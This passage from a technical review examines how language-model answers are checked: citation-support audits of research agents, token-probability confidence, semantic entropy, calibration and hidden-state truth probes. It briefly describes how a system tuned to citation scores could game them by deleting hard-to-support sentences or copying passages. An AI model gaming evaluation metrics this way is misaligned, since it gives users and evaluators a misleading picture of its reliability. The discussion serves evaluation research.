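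In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger audit on ordinary questions. They took 400 questions from each of 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine to programming, and put all 11,200 to ten search-augmented models from five providers. They then downloaded the cited pages, paired each citing sentence with its source, and scored the 761,495 pairs from 1 to 5. In 30.6% of pairs, the sentence distorted its source or had no basis in it (a score of 1 or 2). Rates for individual models ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%.

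Errors add up over a long answer. Claude Sonnet failed on 13.1% of citations, but 62.9% of its responses contained at least one failure, because it used 12.7 citations per response on average. If failures were independent and every response had that many citations, about 83% of responses would contain a failure, so the errors probably cluster in some answers.

Seo and colleagues could download only 58% of the cited pages. They call their failure rates lower bounds because the missing pages were mostly forums and question-and-answer sites, which tend to be weaker sources. That reasoning works for source quality but is less convincing for whether a source supports the sentence citing it, since a forum post can do that too.

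Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, show a similar gap. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the judge found support for only 39% to 77% of the cited claims. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searches, the share of cited claims with support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers blame information overload. Their rule for pairing claims with citations may also contribute, because in a longer report a citation at the end of a passage is checked against more sentences.

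The newest audit of such agents, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), tested whether a report's conclusions are stronger than the cited evidence as a whole supports. For each conclusion, one program searches all the cited documents for support and another searches them for exceptions and contrary findings. A judge then compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (accurate) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The audit covered about 5,700 claims from seven systems on four sets of questions.

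| System | Share of claims scoring 3 or more, across the four sets |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol | 23–32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 | 45–60% |
| DR Tulu and QUEST (open systems) | 55–73% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These levels are less certain than the differences between systems. When two people scored 73 of the claims, they gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. One of them confirmed only 62% of the claims the judge had scored 3 or more. Many of the flagged claims are therefore borderline, and a stricter or more lenient judge would raise or lower all the figures in the table.

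Seo and colleagues found that most citations either fully supported their sentence or were unrelated to its content, with few cases in between. Singha Roy and colleagues, however, found that for most systems more claims fell in the middle of the scale than anywhere else. The two audits measure different things, since a sentence that reports one fact from one page is usually right or wrong, while a conclusion drawn from ten papers can be broadly right but too strong.

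This may be partly because agents don't read most of what they cite. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 the full documents, its share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 61% to 51%. Telling it to match its claims to the evidence, without giving it the documents, reduced the share to 44%. Doing both reduced it to 25%.

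Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, found a similar benefit from showing the model more of each source. When a 4-billion-parameter model saw 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, the share of supported claims rose from 45% to 58%. This fits the results on search depth if adding sources makes the task harder while showing more of each source makes it easier.

### Partial support and claims that need several sources

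Citation recall gives no credit for partial support, and citation precision penalizes it. Suppose the search component's first passage reads "Parliament chose the Canberra site in 1908", and the model cites it for the third sentence. This helps the reader, who now has evidence for half the sentence. But recall stays at 0.67, since nothing supports the part about a compromise, and precision falls from 3/4 to 3/5 because the new citation doesn't count as support. A system tuned to these scores would therefore do better to leave the citation out.

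Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support. Wojtasik and colleagues propose judging each passage separately and giving credit for supporting part of a claim, but they concede that this can't show whether the passages together support the whole claim. Splitting the sentence into smaller claims works better here, because the claim about the date then passes and the one about the compromise fails. It works less well when a qualification applies to the whole sentence, as in "usually, in adults, the drug is safe", because a careless split can turn a cautious statement into several unqualified ones.

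Claims that need several sources create the opposite problem. ALCE checks the cited passages together, so the second Canberra sentence passes. Seo et al. and Onweller et al. check one source at a time, so the same sentence could fail twice even though its sources together fully support it. The failure rates they report may therefore be somewhat too high for answers that combine sources.

Sources can each support part of a claim without together supporting the whole claim. Singha Roy and colleagues describe a report that claimed three techniques for speeding up a model would together let it grow enormously without slowing down. The sources showed that each technique could save time in some settings, but no source had tested all three together. Under the instructions in *CompareDR*, the judge accepts joint evidence only if it doesn't have to add a premise of its own.

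Many errors also enter when a system combines sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open deep-research systems, each made up of several agents that pass text to one another. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. The component of Nvidia's AI-Q that summarised all the documents found by a search made mistakes in 62%.

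The method compares each agent's output with the text that agent received, which separates four faults that citation recall doesn't distinguish. The agent may have invented the claim, taken it from text that had no citation, left out its citation, or cited only some of the sources it needed. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembles them. About 31% of those errors were invented claims, and the rest were citation mistakes. A low recall score can therefore mean that the evidence exists but the report doesn't cite it. The automatic labels matched human labels for 76% of 50 test sentences, so these proportions are approximate.

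### Poor sources that do support the claim

A personal blog can fully support a sentence about a drug dose and still be a bad reason to believe it. The usual answer is to check the quality of sources separately. Seo and colleagues built such a check from a table that rates the credibility of six types of publication in each of ten subject areas, and panels of experts validated the ratings. By this table, 27.1% of citations came from a type of source unsuited to the subject. For most models, the rate nearly doubled on questions about high-stakes subjects such as health, law and money.

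Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but failed to reflect the source in 42.3%. Claude Haiku failed to reflect the source in 12.3% but used unsuitable ones for 30.1%. An audit that used only one of these measures would therefore rank the two models differently depending on which it chose. The source ratings are crude because they depend on the type of publication, so a specialist's careful blog post gets the same score as a careless one.

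*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that every citation in a report can be accurate while the evidence the agent gathered is unrepresentative. Singha Roy and colleagues search for contrary findings only in the documents the report cites, so their method can't detect studies the agent missed or left out. Finding such studies requires a wider search of the literature, and the result depends on how good that search is.

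### Citing only what is easy to support

The Canberra answer would reach a citation recall of 1 if the model deleted the third sentence. The model would be no better at finding evidence, and the user would lose a true and relevant fact. A system could go further and copy a retrieved passage word for word, citing that passage.

Gao and colleagues tested this last trick. Copying the top search result earned nearly perfect citation scores, but the answers were unnaturally long and did badly on a separate measure of fluency. Copying only the first two sentences fixed the length but missed many of the expected answers. They conclude that citation scores are safe to use only alongside measures of fluency and correctness. In a milder case, having ChatGPT write four answers and keeping the one with the best citation recall raised its recall from 73.6% to 84.8%, but did not make the answers more correct.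 The share of expected answers it gave barely changed, from 40.4% to 40.2%. The better citations were still a gain for readers who check sources.

Another defence is to measure whether the answer uses the evidence it should. Chaganti based 63 research questions on published papers and took each paper's reference list as the evidence a good answer would cite. The small model wrote one set of reports from papers it had retrieved itself and another from the listed papers. Its sources supported 58% of cited claims in both sets, so the two would look equal on support alone. But the first set cited only 40% of the listed papers, while the second cited 60%. Multiplying support by this coverage gave scores of 0.22 and 0.33. The reference list is an imperfect standard because a good answer may cite relevant papers that aren't on it.

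Neither figure includes sentences without citations, which made up more than half of every set of reports in Chaganti's study. ALCE counts all such sentences as failures, so a system can't avoid a penalty for weak claims by leaving them uncited. But *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) found that some statements don't need a citation, and ALCE's rule penalises those too. Hirsch and colleagues instead use a language model to decide which sentences need one, but that judgment can also be wrong.

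*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes ReportBench, which checks cited statements against their sources and uncited ones against the web, so a system can't avoid the check by leaving out a citation. For uncited statements, though, the benchmark tests whether evidence exists somewhere on the web, and the user still has to find it.

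## Checks against the model's token probabilities

Readers can't check a sentence against a cited passage if it has no citation, but the model still computed a probability for every token in it. On one view, these probabilities show the model's confidence in an answer better than its wording does. A model that always writes its most probable token produces the same sentence, "The capital of Australia is Canberra", whether Canberra had a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

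*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why token probabilities can be more reliable than a model's stated confidence. Token probabilities come directly from the distribution the model learned, while stated confidence also depends on how well the model can describe its own uncertainty. Small models describe it badly. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they were right. The spread of their logits separated right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence did.

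This view is hard to apply because investigators can compute several probabilities for a model's answer, and these often disagree.

### Five probabilities for one answer

Suppose a user asks, "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Answer yes or no." The cheapest method reads the logits at the first position of the reply and applies the softmax to the permitted labels alone. For K labels with logits z, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, write this *first-token probability* as

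pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a *temperature* that researchers can fit on labelled examples to make the probabilities more or less extreme. With two labels and T = 1, the result depends only on the margin, so a margin of 1.7 for "yes" gives 0.85. A cut-off of 0.5 is the same as a margin of zero, which was the wrong threshold for the small model that Villuri and colleagues tested.

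This formula ignores every other token in the vocabulary. The *label mass* measures how much it ignores:

M = Σₖ P(tₖ)

Here the tₖ are the distinct first tokens of the permitted answers, and P is the probability before rescaling. When T is 1, dividing each P(tₖ) by M gives pₖ, as constrained decoding divides by Z. The sum should include all spellings, because "yes", "Yes" and "Yes" with a space before it are different tokens. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) examined a test of whether models that read images report objects that aren't there. Counting only one token per answer inflated the measured share of "yes" replies to 76% on one part of the test.

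For longer answers, an investigator can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in each candidate c and rescale over the candidates. Ding (2026), in *JET*, gives the *probability of the full answer text* and its rescaled form as

L(c) = Πₜ P(yₜ | question, earlier tokens of c)

q(c) = L(c) / Σ_d L(d)

In Ding's example, two candidates with likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.02 get q values of 0.75 and 0.25 when the likelihoods are rescaled to sum to 1, although the model gives the two a combined probability of only 8%. Ding warns that wording, length and the choice of candidates all affect q, and that adding or duplicating a candidate changes q for the others.

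The probability of a long answer's first token can only overestimate the probability of the whole answer. For example, "New" may be a likely first token because the model is about to write "New Delhi", which isn't evidence for "New York". *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) therefore checks whether the model would go on to complete the intended answer and sets the probability to zero if it wouldn't. It also assigns leftover probability to a category called OTHER instead of rescaling the answers' probabilities to sum to one.

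The fourth method asks the model about its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, a model first proposes an answer and then judges whether that answer is true:

P(True) = P("True" | question, proposed answer, request for a verdict)

Larger models were well calibrated on true/false and multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and P(True) worked better when the model saw several of its own answers before judging one. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, instead add up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "true" and of all that mean "false", and measure certainty as the difference between the two sums. When the two most probable tokens agree, however, they set certainty to 1, which can overstate it. For example, if "True"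 has probability 0.36, "true" 0.33 and "False" 0.31, certainty is set to 1 although the sums differ by only 0.38.

Finally, the model can state a probability in its text, such as "Probability: 0.8", and a program then extracts it. For many commercial systems, this has been the only one of the five methods available. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI supplied log-probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but that none were available for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and two reasoning models.

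### When a rescaled 0.9 means almost nothing

Suppose a model is asked "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Answer yes or no." and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.018 and "No" 0.002. The other 0.98 goes to openings such as "The" and "Sydney".

| | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.018 | 0.90 |
| No | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| Anything else | 0.980 | Dropped |

The rescaled figures in the last column describe only the 2% of replies that start with a permitted label. A program that reads only that column reports that the model is 90% sure of Sydney. If 95% of the replies with other openings go on to say that the capital is Canberra, then 0.002 + 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, of all replies contradict the claim.

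Label mass limits how wrong the rescaled probability can be. If every reply that begins with "yes" or "no" gives that answer, the share of all replies that answer "yes" lies between pM and pM + (1 − M), where p is the rescaled probability of "yes" and M is the label mass. In this example, p is 0.9 and the range is 0.018 to 0.998. With a label mass of 0.97, the range would be 0.873 to 0.903.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found a far more extreme real case. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, allowing only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Several models began by answering the quoted question. On the smallest of three Qwen3 models, the five permitted numbers had a median label mass of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the scoring program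 still turned that into a forecast. Averaged over the three models, the forecasts were no better than chance at ranking readers who were right above those who were wrong (AUROC 0.49).

The fix, called *prefilling*, was to write the start of the model's reply, "Out of 100 such readers, about", and read the next token. Prefilling raised the median label mass from below one half to above one half on all nine models tested, and it raised the AUROC for the three Qwen3 models to 0.62. The forecasts were still poor as probabilities, with a mean squared error (the *Brier score*) of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%.

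A rescaled score can be useful even when the label mass is small. Guo and colleagues also tested the P(True) estimator in lm-polygraph, a widely used software library. The estimator reads the probability of "True" at a position where Qwen3 models usually write a letter. Its AUROC was 0.50 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 0.47 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Rescaling "True" against "False" at the same position raised these to 0.66 and 0.86, even though the median mass on the two words was below one in ten million. Rescaling didn't make the forecasts about readers useful. A small label mass is therefore a warning that requires no labelled data, but only a comparison with known outcomes can show whether a particular score is useful.

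A large label mass doesn't guarantee a usable score either. In one of the team's tests, the prompt left out the space that should come before a rating. Adding a space to the start of each of the five permitted ratings raised their mass on one model from about 0.00001 to 0.99. But all five ratings then began with the same token, a space, so the probabilities at the first token couldn't distinguish a rating of 1 from a rating of 5.

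Label mass varies widely even on simple requests. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked models to choose a number and measured the probability that they would reply with a valid whole number and nothing else. With 30 numbers to choose from, this probability ranged from 0.21 to nearly 1 across the models and prompts kept for analysis. One model fell below 0.0001 even with a prefilled reply, so prefilling also needs testing.

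The simplest precaution is to report the probability before and after rescaling, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) does. The paper also notes that neither figure measures the probability of the final answer if a model reasons at length before answering, a limit that matters for current systems.

### One answer in several wordings

Rescaling also can't correct for a model that splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. If only "computer" is listed as an option, the probability the model gives to "PC" isn't counted towards it, and a wrong option may score higher.

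Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.35 to "Canberra", 0.25 to "The city of Canberra" and 0.40 to "Sydney". The most probable string is "Sydney", but the most probable answer is Canberra, with a total of 0.60. Holtzman and colleagues compensate by reweighting each option according to how probable it is in the general context of the task, before the model sees the question. This stops a phrase from winning just because it is common, but it doesn't find the other wordings of an answer and add up their probabilities.

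*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the problem can be ignored when the total probability of all strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, because reassigning that probability couldn't change the winner. In the example, 0.25 lies outside the list and the gap is 0.05, so the winner could change. With "Canberra" at 0.60, "Sydney" at 0.30 and everything else at 0.10, the gap would be 0.30 and the winner couldn't change. The paper also shows that making a model put more probability on the listed options doesn't always make its choices more accurate.

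Open questions have no list of options, so researchers have to discover the alternatives by sampling. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a method called *semantic entropy*, which measures uncertainty over meanings instead of words. A program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and adds up the probabilities within each group. It then computes the entropy of the groups:

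P(C) = Σ P(s), over all answers s in group C

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C), over all groups

Entropy is zero when every answer falls in one group and rises as the probability spreads across groups. Suppose ten sampled answers to the capital question are "Canberra" five times, "The city of Canberra" twice, "It's Canberra" once and "Sydney" twice. If we treat their frequencies as probabilities and use natural logarithms, the entropy of the four strings is 1.22. Grouping the first three gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2, and the entropy falls to 0.50, because most of the original entropy came from differences in phrasing.

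The result depends on how the program decides that two answers mean the same thing. Under the usual rule, set out in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), an entailment classifier must judge that each answer implies the other. "Canberra, which has housed parliament since 1927" implies "Canberra", but not the reverse, so a model that sometimes adds this detail can look uncertain about which city is the capital. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) argues that answers should be compared by the facts they state. It also describes a variant, kernel language entropy, that replaces the yes-or-no grouping with degrees of similarity.

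*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers without the classifier. It converts each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and puts answers with similar lists in the same group. A possible weakness is that answers differing only in a date or a name may also be grouped together, although that difference often matters most for factual questions.

### First tokens and written answers

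Early multiple-choice tests often took the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared that letter with the model's written answer. They ran six Llama 2 and Mistral models on survey questions about public issues and on MMLU. With the loosest instructions, the letter and the written answer differed on 66% of survey questions for the smallest Llama 2 model. On MMLU, the mismatch rate ranged from 9.0% to 51.4%, and scoring by first tokens could understate what a model knew. The smallest Llama 2 scored 41.0% by its written answers but 34.9% by its first tokens.

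The mismatch arose mainly because models opened with phrases such as "Sure" or refused to answer. Telling them to start with a letter reduced the mismatch for most models but didn't remove it. Showing an example that ended in "Answer: C" often made it worse. With that example in the prompt, the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

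Most of the same team then tested which of the two answers was more stable (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Look at the Text*). Written answers changed less than first-token choices when the researchers reordered the options or added typing errors, provided the two often disagreed to begin with. On Gemma 7B, they disagreed on 56.8% of questions, and accuracy was 50.8% from the text and 30.2% from the first token. Mistral 7B usually began with the option letter, as asked, and the choice of method made almost no difference.

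These are old models, and later ones generally follow format instructions better, but the forecasts about readers show that the problem remains. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) also describes a failure that label mass would miss. A reply such as "A possible answer could be C" begins with the permitted label "A", used here as an article. The only way to notice this is to let the model finish and read the reply.

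In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model begin its solutions to school mathematics problems with each of its 20 most probable first tokens in turn, then let it continue normally. The top-ranked token was about 50,000 times as probable as the twentieth, with an average probability of 0.653 compared with 0.000013. But solutions that began with the top-ranked token were correct only slightly more often, at 87.69% compared with 85.41%.

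This happened because the tokens were openers such as "First", "Let" and "To", which came before any of the model's reasoning, so their probabilities reflected only a habit of phrasing. The result rules out using first-token probabilities as a sign of correctness when a model explains before it concludes, but it doesn't count against using them when the first token is the answer. Later training may create the habit. In the base version of Gemma 4 31B, the probabilities were less concentrated and correctness fell with rank. In the version trained to follow instructions, nearly all the probability was on one opener and correctness hardly changed with rank.

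### Calibration, and whether token probabilities beat stated ones

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers whose correctness they know into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* weights the differences by bin size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If 60 answers given a probability of 0.9 are right 80% of the time and 40 answers given 0.6 are right 60% of the time, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. A low error doesn't mean the probabilities are informative, because a system that assigns 0.5 to every answer has an error of zero if half its answers are right.

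Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence in five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability, which they calculated as the geometric mean over the answer's tokens.

| Score for the same answers | AUROC | Calibration error |
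|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones better than stated confidence did when measured in the prompt that had produced the answers, but worse when measured after a bare question. Most of the change came from the instruction, since adding a request for a short answer to the bare question was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence. The average token probability rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 in the original prompt, but the calibration error hardly changed because the scores went from too low to too high. A threshold chosen in one context would therefore be useless in the other. Kim and Kang advise measuring the probability in the prompt where it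 will be used and reporting that prompt in full.

Stated confidence did badly on a simpler test, in which the researchers supplied the answers. The models gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence on average than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs they gave the correct answer less confidence. Using the standard name for a correct answer instead of a listed alternative raised confidence by 0.114, about twice as much.

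Leading models also have this problem. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that several had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Wang, Khalid and colleagues report a calibration error of 23.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence on scientific claims, compared with 12.9 for their own score. Their score uses both token probabilities and the consistency of the model's explanations, so the improvement can't be attributed to token probabilities alone.

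*Depth or Description?* (2026), however, compared stated and token probabilities from Qwen, GLM, Nemotron and Gemma models with outside facts and found evidence on the other side. The pooled scores had almost equal calibration errors (0.089 for stated and 0.095 for token probabilities). But *log loss*, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, ranged across single models from 0.25 to 0.69 for stated probabilities and from 0.80 to 1.87 for token probabilities. The token scores were more often both close to 0 or 1 and wrong. The paper concludes that token log-probabilities "are not automatically probabilities".

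These results are consistent if token probabilities are treated primarily as a way to rank answers. With the right prompt, they are often better than stated confidence at identifying which answers to doubt, but they may need correcting on labelled examples before 0.9 can be taken to mean a 90% chance of being correct. Chatbot users usually see only the text, so *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that stated confidence also needs to be well calibrated, regardless of the token probabilities.

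Even a good correction can fail when a system uses the scores to choose among answers. Zhuang and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter model to score answers one at a time, and 92% of the answers it scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were right. When the system generated 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score, only 78% of the kept answers in that range were right, because the highest of 32 scores is more likely to be an overestimate.

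### Coherence between related questions

Besides negation, the September 2026 test by Li and colleagues covers several other relations that probability theory fixes between the answers to related questions.

The researchers used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 items, a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, passages from medical research support a yes, no or uncertain answer to a question. For each label X, the researchers asked whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. They also asked which label applies, making ten questions per item. The three labels per item give 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

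The test compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. In the table, s is the probability that the model answers "yes" to "the label is X", n is the probability of "yes" to "the label is not X", and d is the probability of "yes" to "the label is Y or Z". The last value, c, is the probability of X when the model chooses among X, Y and Z.

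| What should hold | Identity | Mean violation, Jev | Mean violation, Qwen3.8-27B (first token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation sum to one | s + n = 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Three exclusive labels sum to one | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| Separate and joint questions agree | s = c | 0.091 | 0.131 |
| A label and "one of the other two" sum to one | s + d = 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
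| Two wordings of the same claim agree | n = d | 0.060 | 0.106 |

When Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities were inconsistent, the model usually rejected both a statement and its negation (196 pairs) rather than accepting both (4 pairs). For the entailment label, which means that the second sentence follows from the first, it gave an average probability of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". The two should sum to 1 but sum to only 0.53.

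When the same model stated its probabilities in words, the mean violation for negation fell to 0.122 and the direction reversed, with the model accepting both claims in 47 pairs and rejecting both in 10. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from how the probability is read and not from an underlying judgment. The stated probabilities were more consistent with each other here, which weakens the case for token probabilities as the better guide. However, the stated probabilities were very coarse, with 70% of them at either 0.95 or 0.05.

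Some of the measured violation could have been noise, because identical requests can return slightly different numbers. The researchers repeated questions to calculate a *noise floor*, the violation that a perfectly coherent system with the same random variation would show. Jev's violation was about five times its floor of 0.013, and the violation for Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities was nearly fifty times their floor of 0.006.

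Low label mass doesn't explain the result either. The median mass for Qwen3.8-27B was 0.968, and leaving out every reading below 0.8 changed the gap between the two systems by only 0.001. Qwen's average violation was still 0.272 where it was most confident, meaning its answer to the first question was closest to 0 or 1, while Jev's fell to 0.018 in the equivalent group.

The test can also reveal a calibration error without using the correct answers. Exactly one of the three labels is right, so the probabilities given to single labels should average one third. Jev's averaged 0.380, which is too high and means that its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. Asking Jev only to choose among the three would not have revealed this error, because the probabilities it gives for that question always sum to one.

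Li and colleagues didn't test ordinary rewording, so some of the violations may come from sensitivity to phrasing rather than a failure of logic. They also ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off, and they cite other work in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. For systems like the two they tested, an engineer still shouldn't combine probabilities from differently worded questions in one rule, or treat three separate yes/no answers as if they formed a distribution.

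Zhuang and colleagues applied the sum-to-one test to their StartLux models, which they had trained to return probabilities over fixed options. They turned each option into a separate yes/no question and measured how far the sum of the "yes" probabilities was from one. For the versions that answer without reasoning, the average error fell from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.04 at 27 billion.

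Size alone probably isn't the reason, since Qwen3.8-27B is just as large and had a sum-to-one error of 0.319 on three labels. The questions and the training also differed. The improvement was also uneven. From the 4-billion-parameter version to the 9-billion one, the sum-to-one error rose from 0.10 to 0.13, while the calibration error on a separate set of decisions fell from 7.3 to 6.4 percentage points.

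### Errors that are firm and coherent

A system that answers one third to every question about a single label and two thirds to every question about its negation would pass all of Li and colleagues' checks, but its answers would be useless. This failure is easy to detect because the answers never change from one item to the next. A firm false belief is harder to detect. The model that gives "Sydney" 0.95 and "not Sydney" 0.05 could also have a label mass of 0.99, write Sydney in every sampled answer (a semantic entropy of zero) and state that it is 95% confident, so none of these readings would reveal the error.

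Models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) collected such cases, in which the wrong answers had high probability and low semantic entropy. Changing the prompt was enough to produce these errors. *HACK* (2025) found that Mistral models made more of them when sampling was less random, because the samples then agreed with each other more often.

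Measuring calibration against labelled answers would show how often high-probability answers are wrong. But if 95% of the answers given a probability of 0.95 are right, the model is perfectly calibrated at that level, and a reader still can't tell from the probabilities which 5% are wrong.

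## Checks against hidden states with trained probes

When a model gives a false answer with high probability, neither the text nor the token probabilities indicate the error. The model's hidden states might, if they contain information about whether the answer is true that the output leaves out. If so, the answer should be checked against them.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives a reason to expect this. A model predicts text better if it can distinguish true sentences from false ones, because different text tends to follow them. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the next sentence may well explain that this is an old misconception. The model can still write a false sentence, because it commits to each token before generating the next. In 2023, GPT-4 completed "Pluto is the smallest" with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.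 It could have written "of the nine planets recognised before 2006", which is true, but the opening words had made a true ending hard to produce.

### Building a probe

A researcher first collects statements or answers and labels each one true or false. Azaria and Mitchell made most of their statements from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became false when they replaced the 1 with a 34 from another row. The model can also write the answers, which a person or another model then compares with reference answers. These answers are closer to what the probe will be used on, but their labels are less certain.

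The researcher then runs each statement through the model and saves the hidden state at one layer and one token position. Researchers usually choose the last token because only that position can draw on the whole statement. Layers near the input mostly contain information about wording, and the final layers are specialized for predicting the next token, so a layer in between often works best. In the smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested, probes scored an AUROC of at most about 0.60 up to layer 4 and about 0.95 by layer 16. *LUMOS* (2026) follows the common procedure of trying every layer and keeping the one with the highest AUROC on examples set aside for this purpose. Choosing the layer on the test examples would make the probe look better than it is.

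The simplest probe is a *logistic regression*. For a hidden state h, a list of weights w and a constant b, its score is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

If a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.5 and −0.4, with weights of 1.2 and −0.5 and a constant of 0.3, the sum would be 2.3 and the score 0.91. Training chooses the weights and the constant that minimise

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

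where yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The first part is large when the probe gives false statements high scores or true ones low scores. The second part penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights and a few thousand examples could fit accidental patterns in the training set. In *No answer needed*, which trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, 2,560 labelled examples were enough on almost all datasets.

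Finally, the researcher tests the probe on topics that weren't in its training data, because a probe trained and tested only on statements about cities might have learned something specific to cities. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on five topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this with each topic held out in turn.

If the model writes "Sydney" and the probe scores the sentence 0.08, the hidden state resembles those of the false statements in the probe's training set. This does not show that the model had computed "Canberra", and the probe may be wrong. If 10 of 100 answers are false and a probe labels 80% of both true and false answers correctly, it will flag 8 false answers and 18 true ones, so only 31% of the flagged answers would be errors. The flags are still useful for deciding which answers to look up first, since only 2 of the 74 unflagged answers would be false.

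### Early probes for truth

Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network as their probe instead of a logistic regression. Their dataset had 6,084 sentences on six topics. On topics left out of training, the probe classified 71% of sentences correctly using the best layer of OPT-6.7B and 83% using the best layer of Llama 2 7B. OPT-6.7B classified 54% correctly when asked directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt.

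The probe did worse on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B, about half of them true. Its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and the best layer was not the same as before. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88, based on a sample of the same sentences, improved the best result to 71%. GPT-4 labelled 84% of these sentences correctly from the text alone. The method is still in use, and *LUMOS* adapts it to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and picking the one with the highest score.

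A probe trained on human labels may repeat human mistakes, and nobody can supply labels for questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore replaced labels with a rule of logic. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, answers each question once with "Yes" and once with "No" and saves both hidden states. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives the two versions scores p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average over all questions of

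(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

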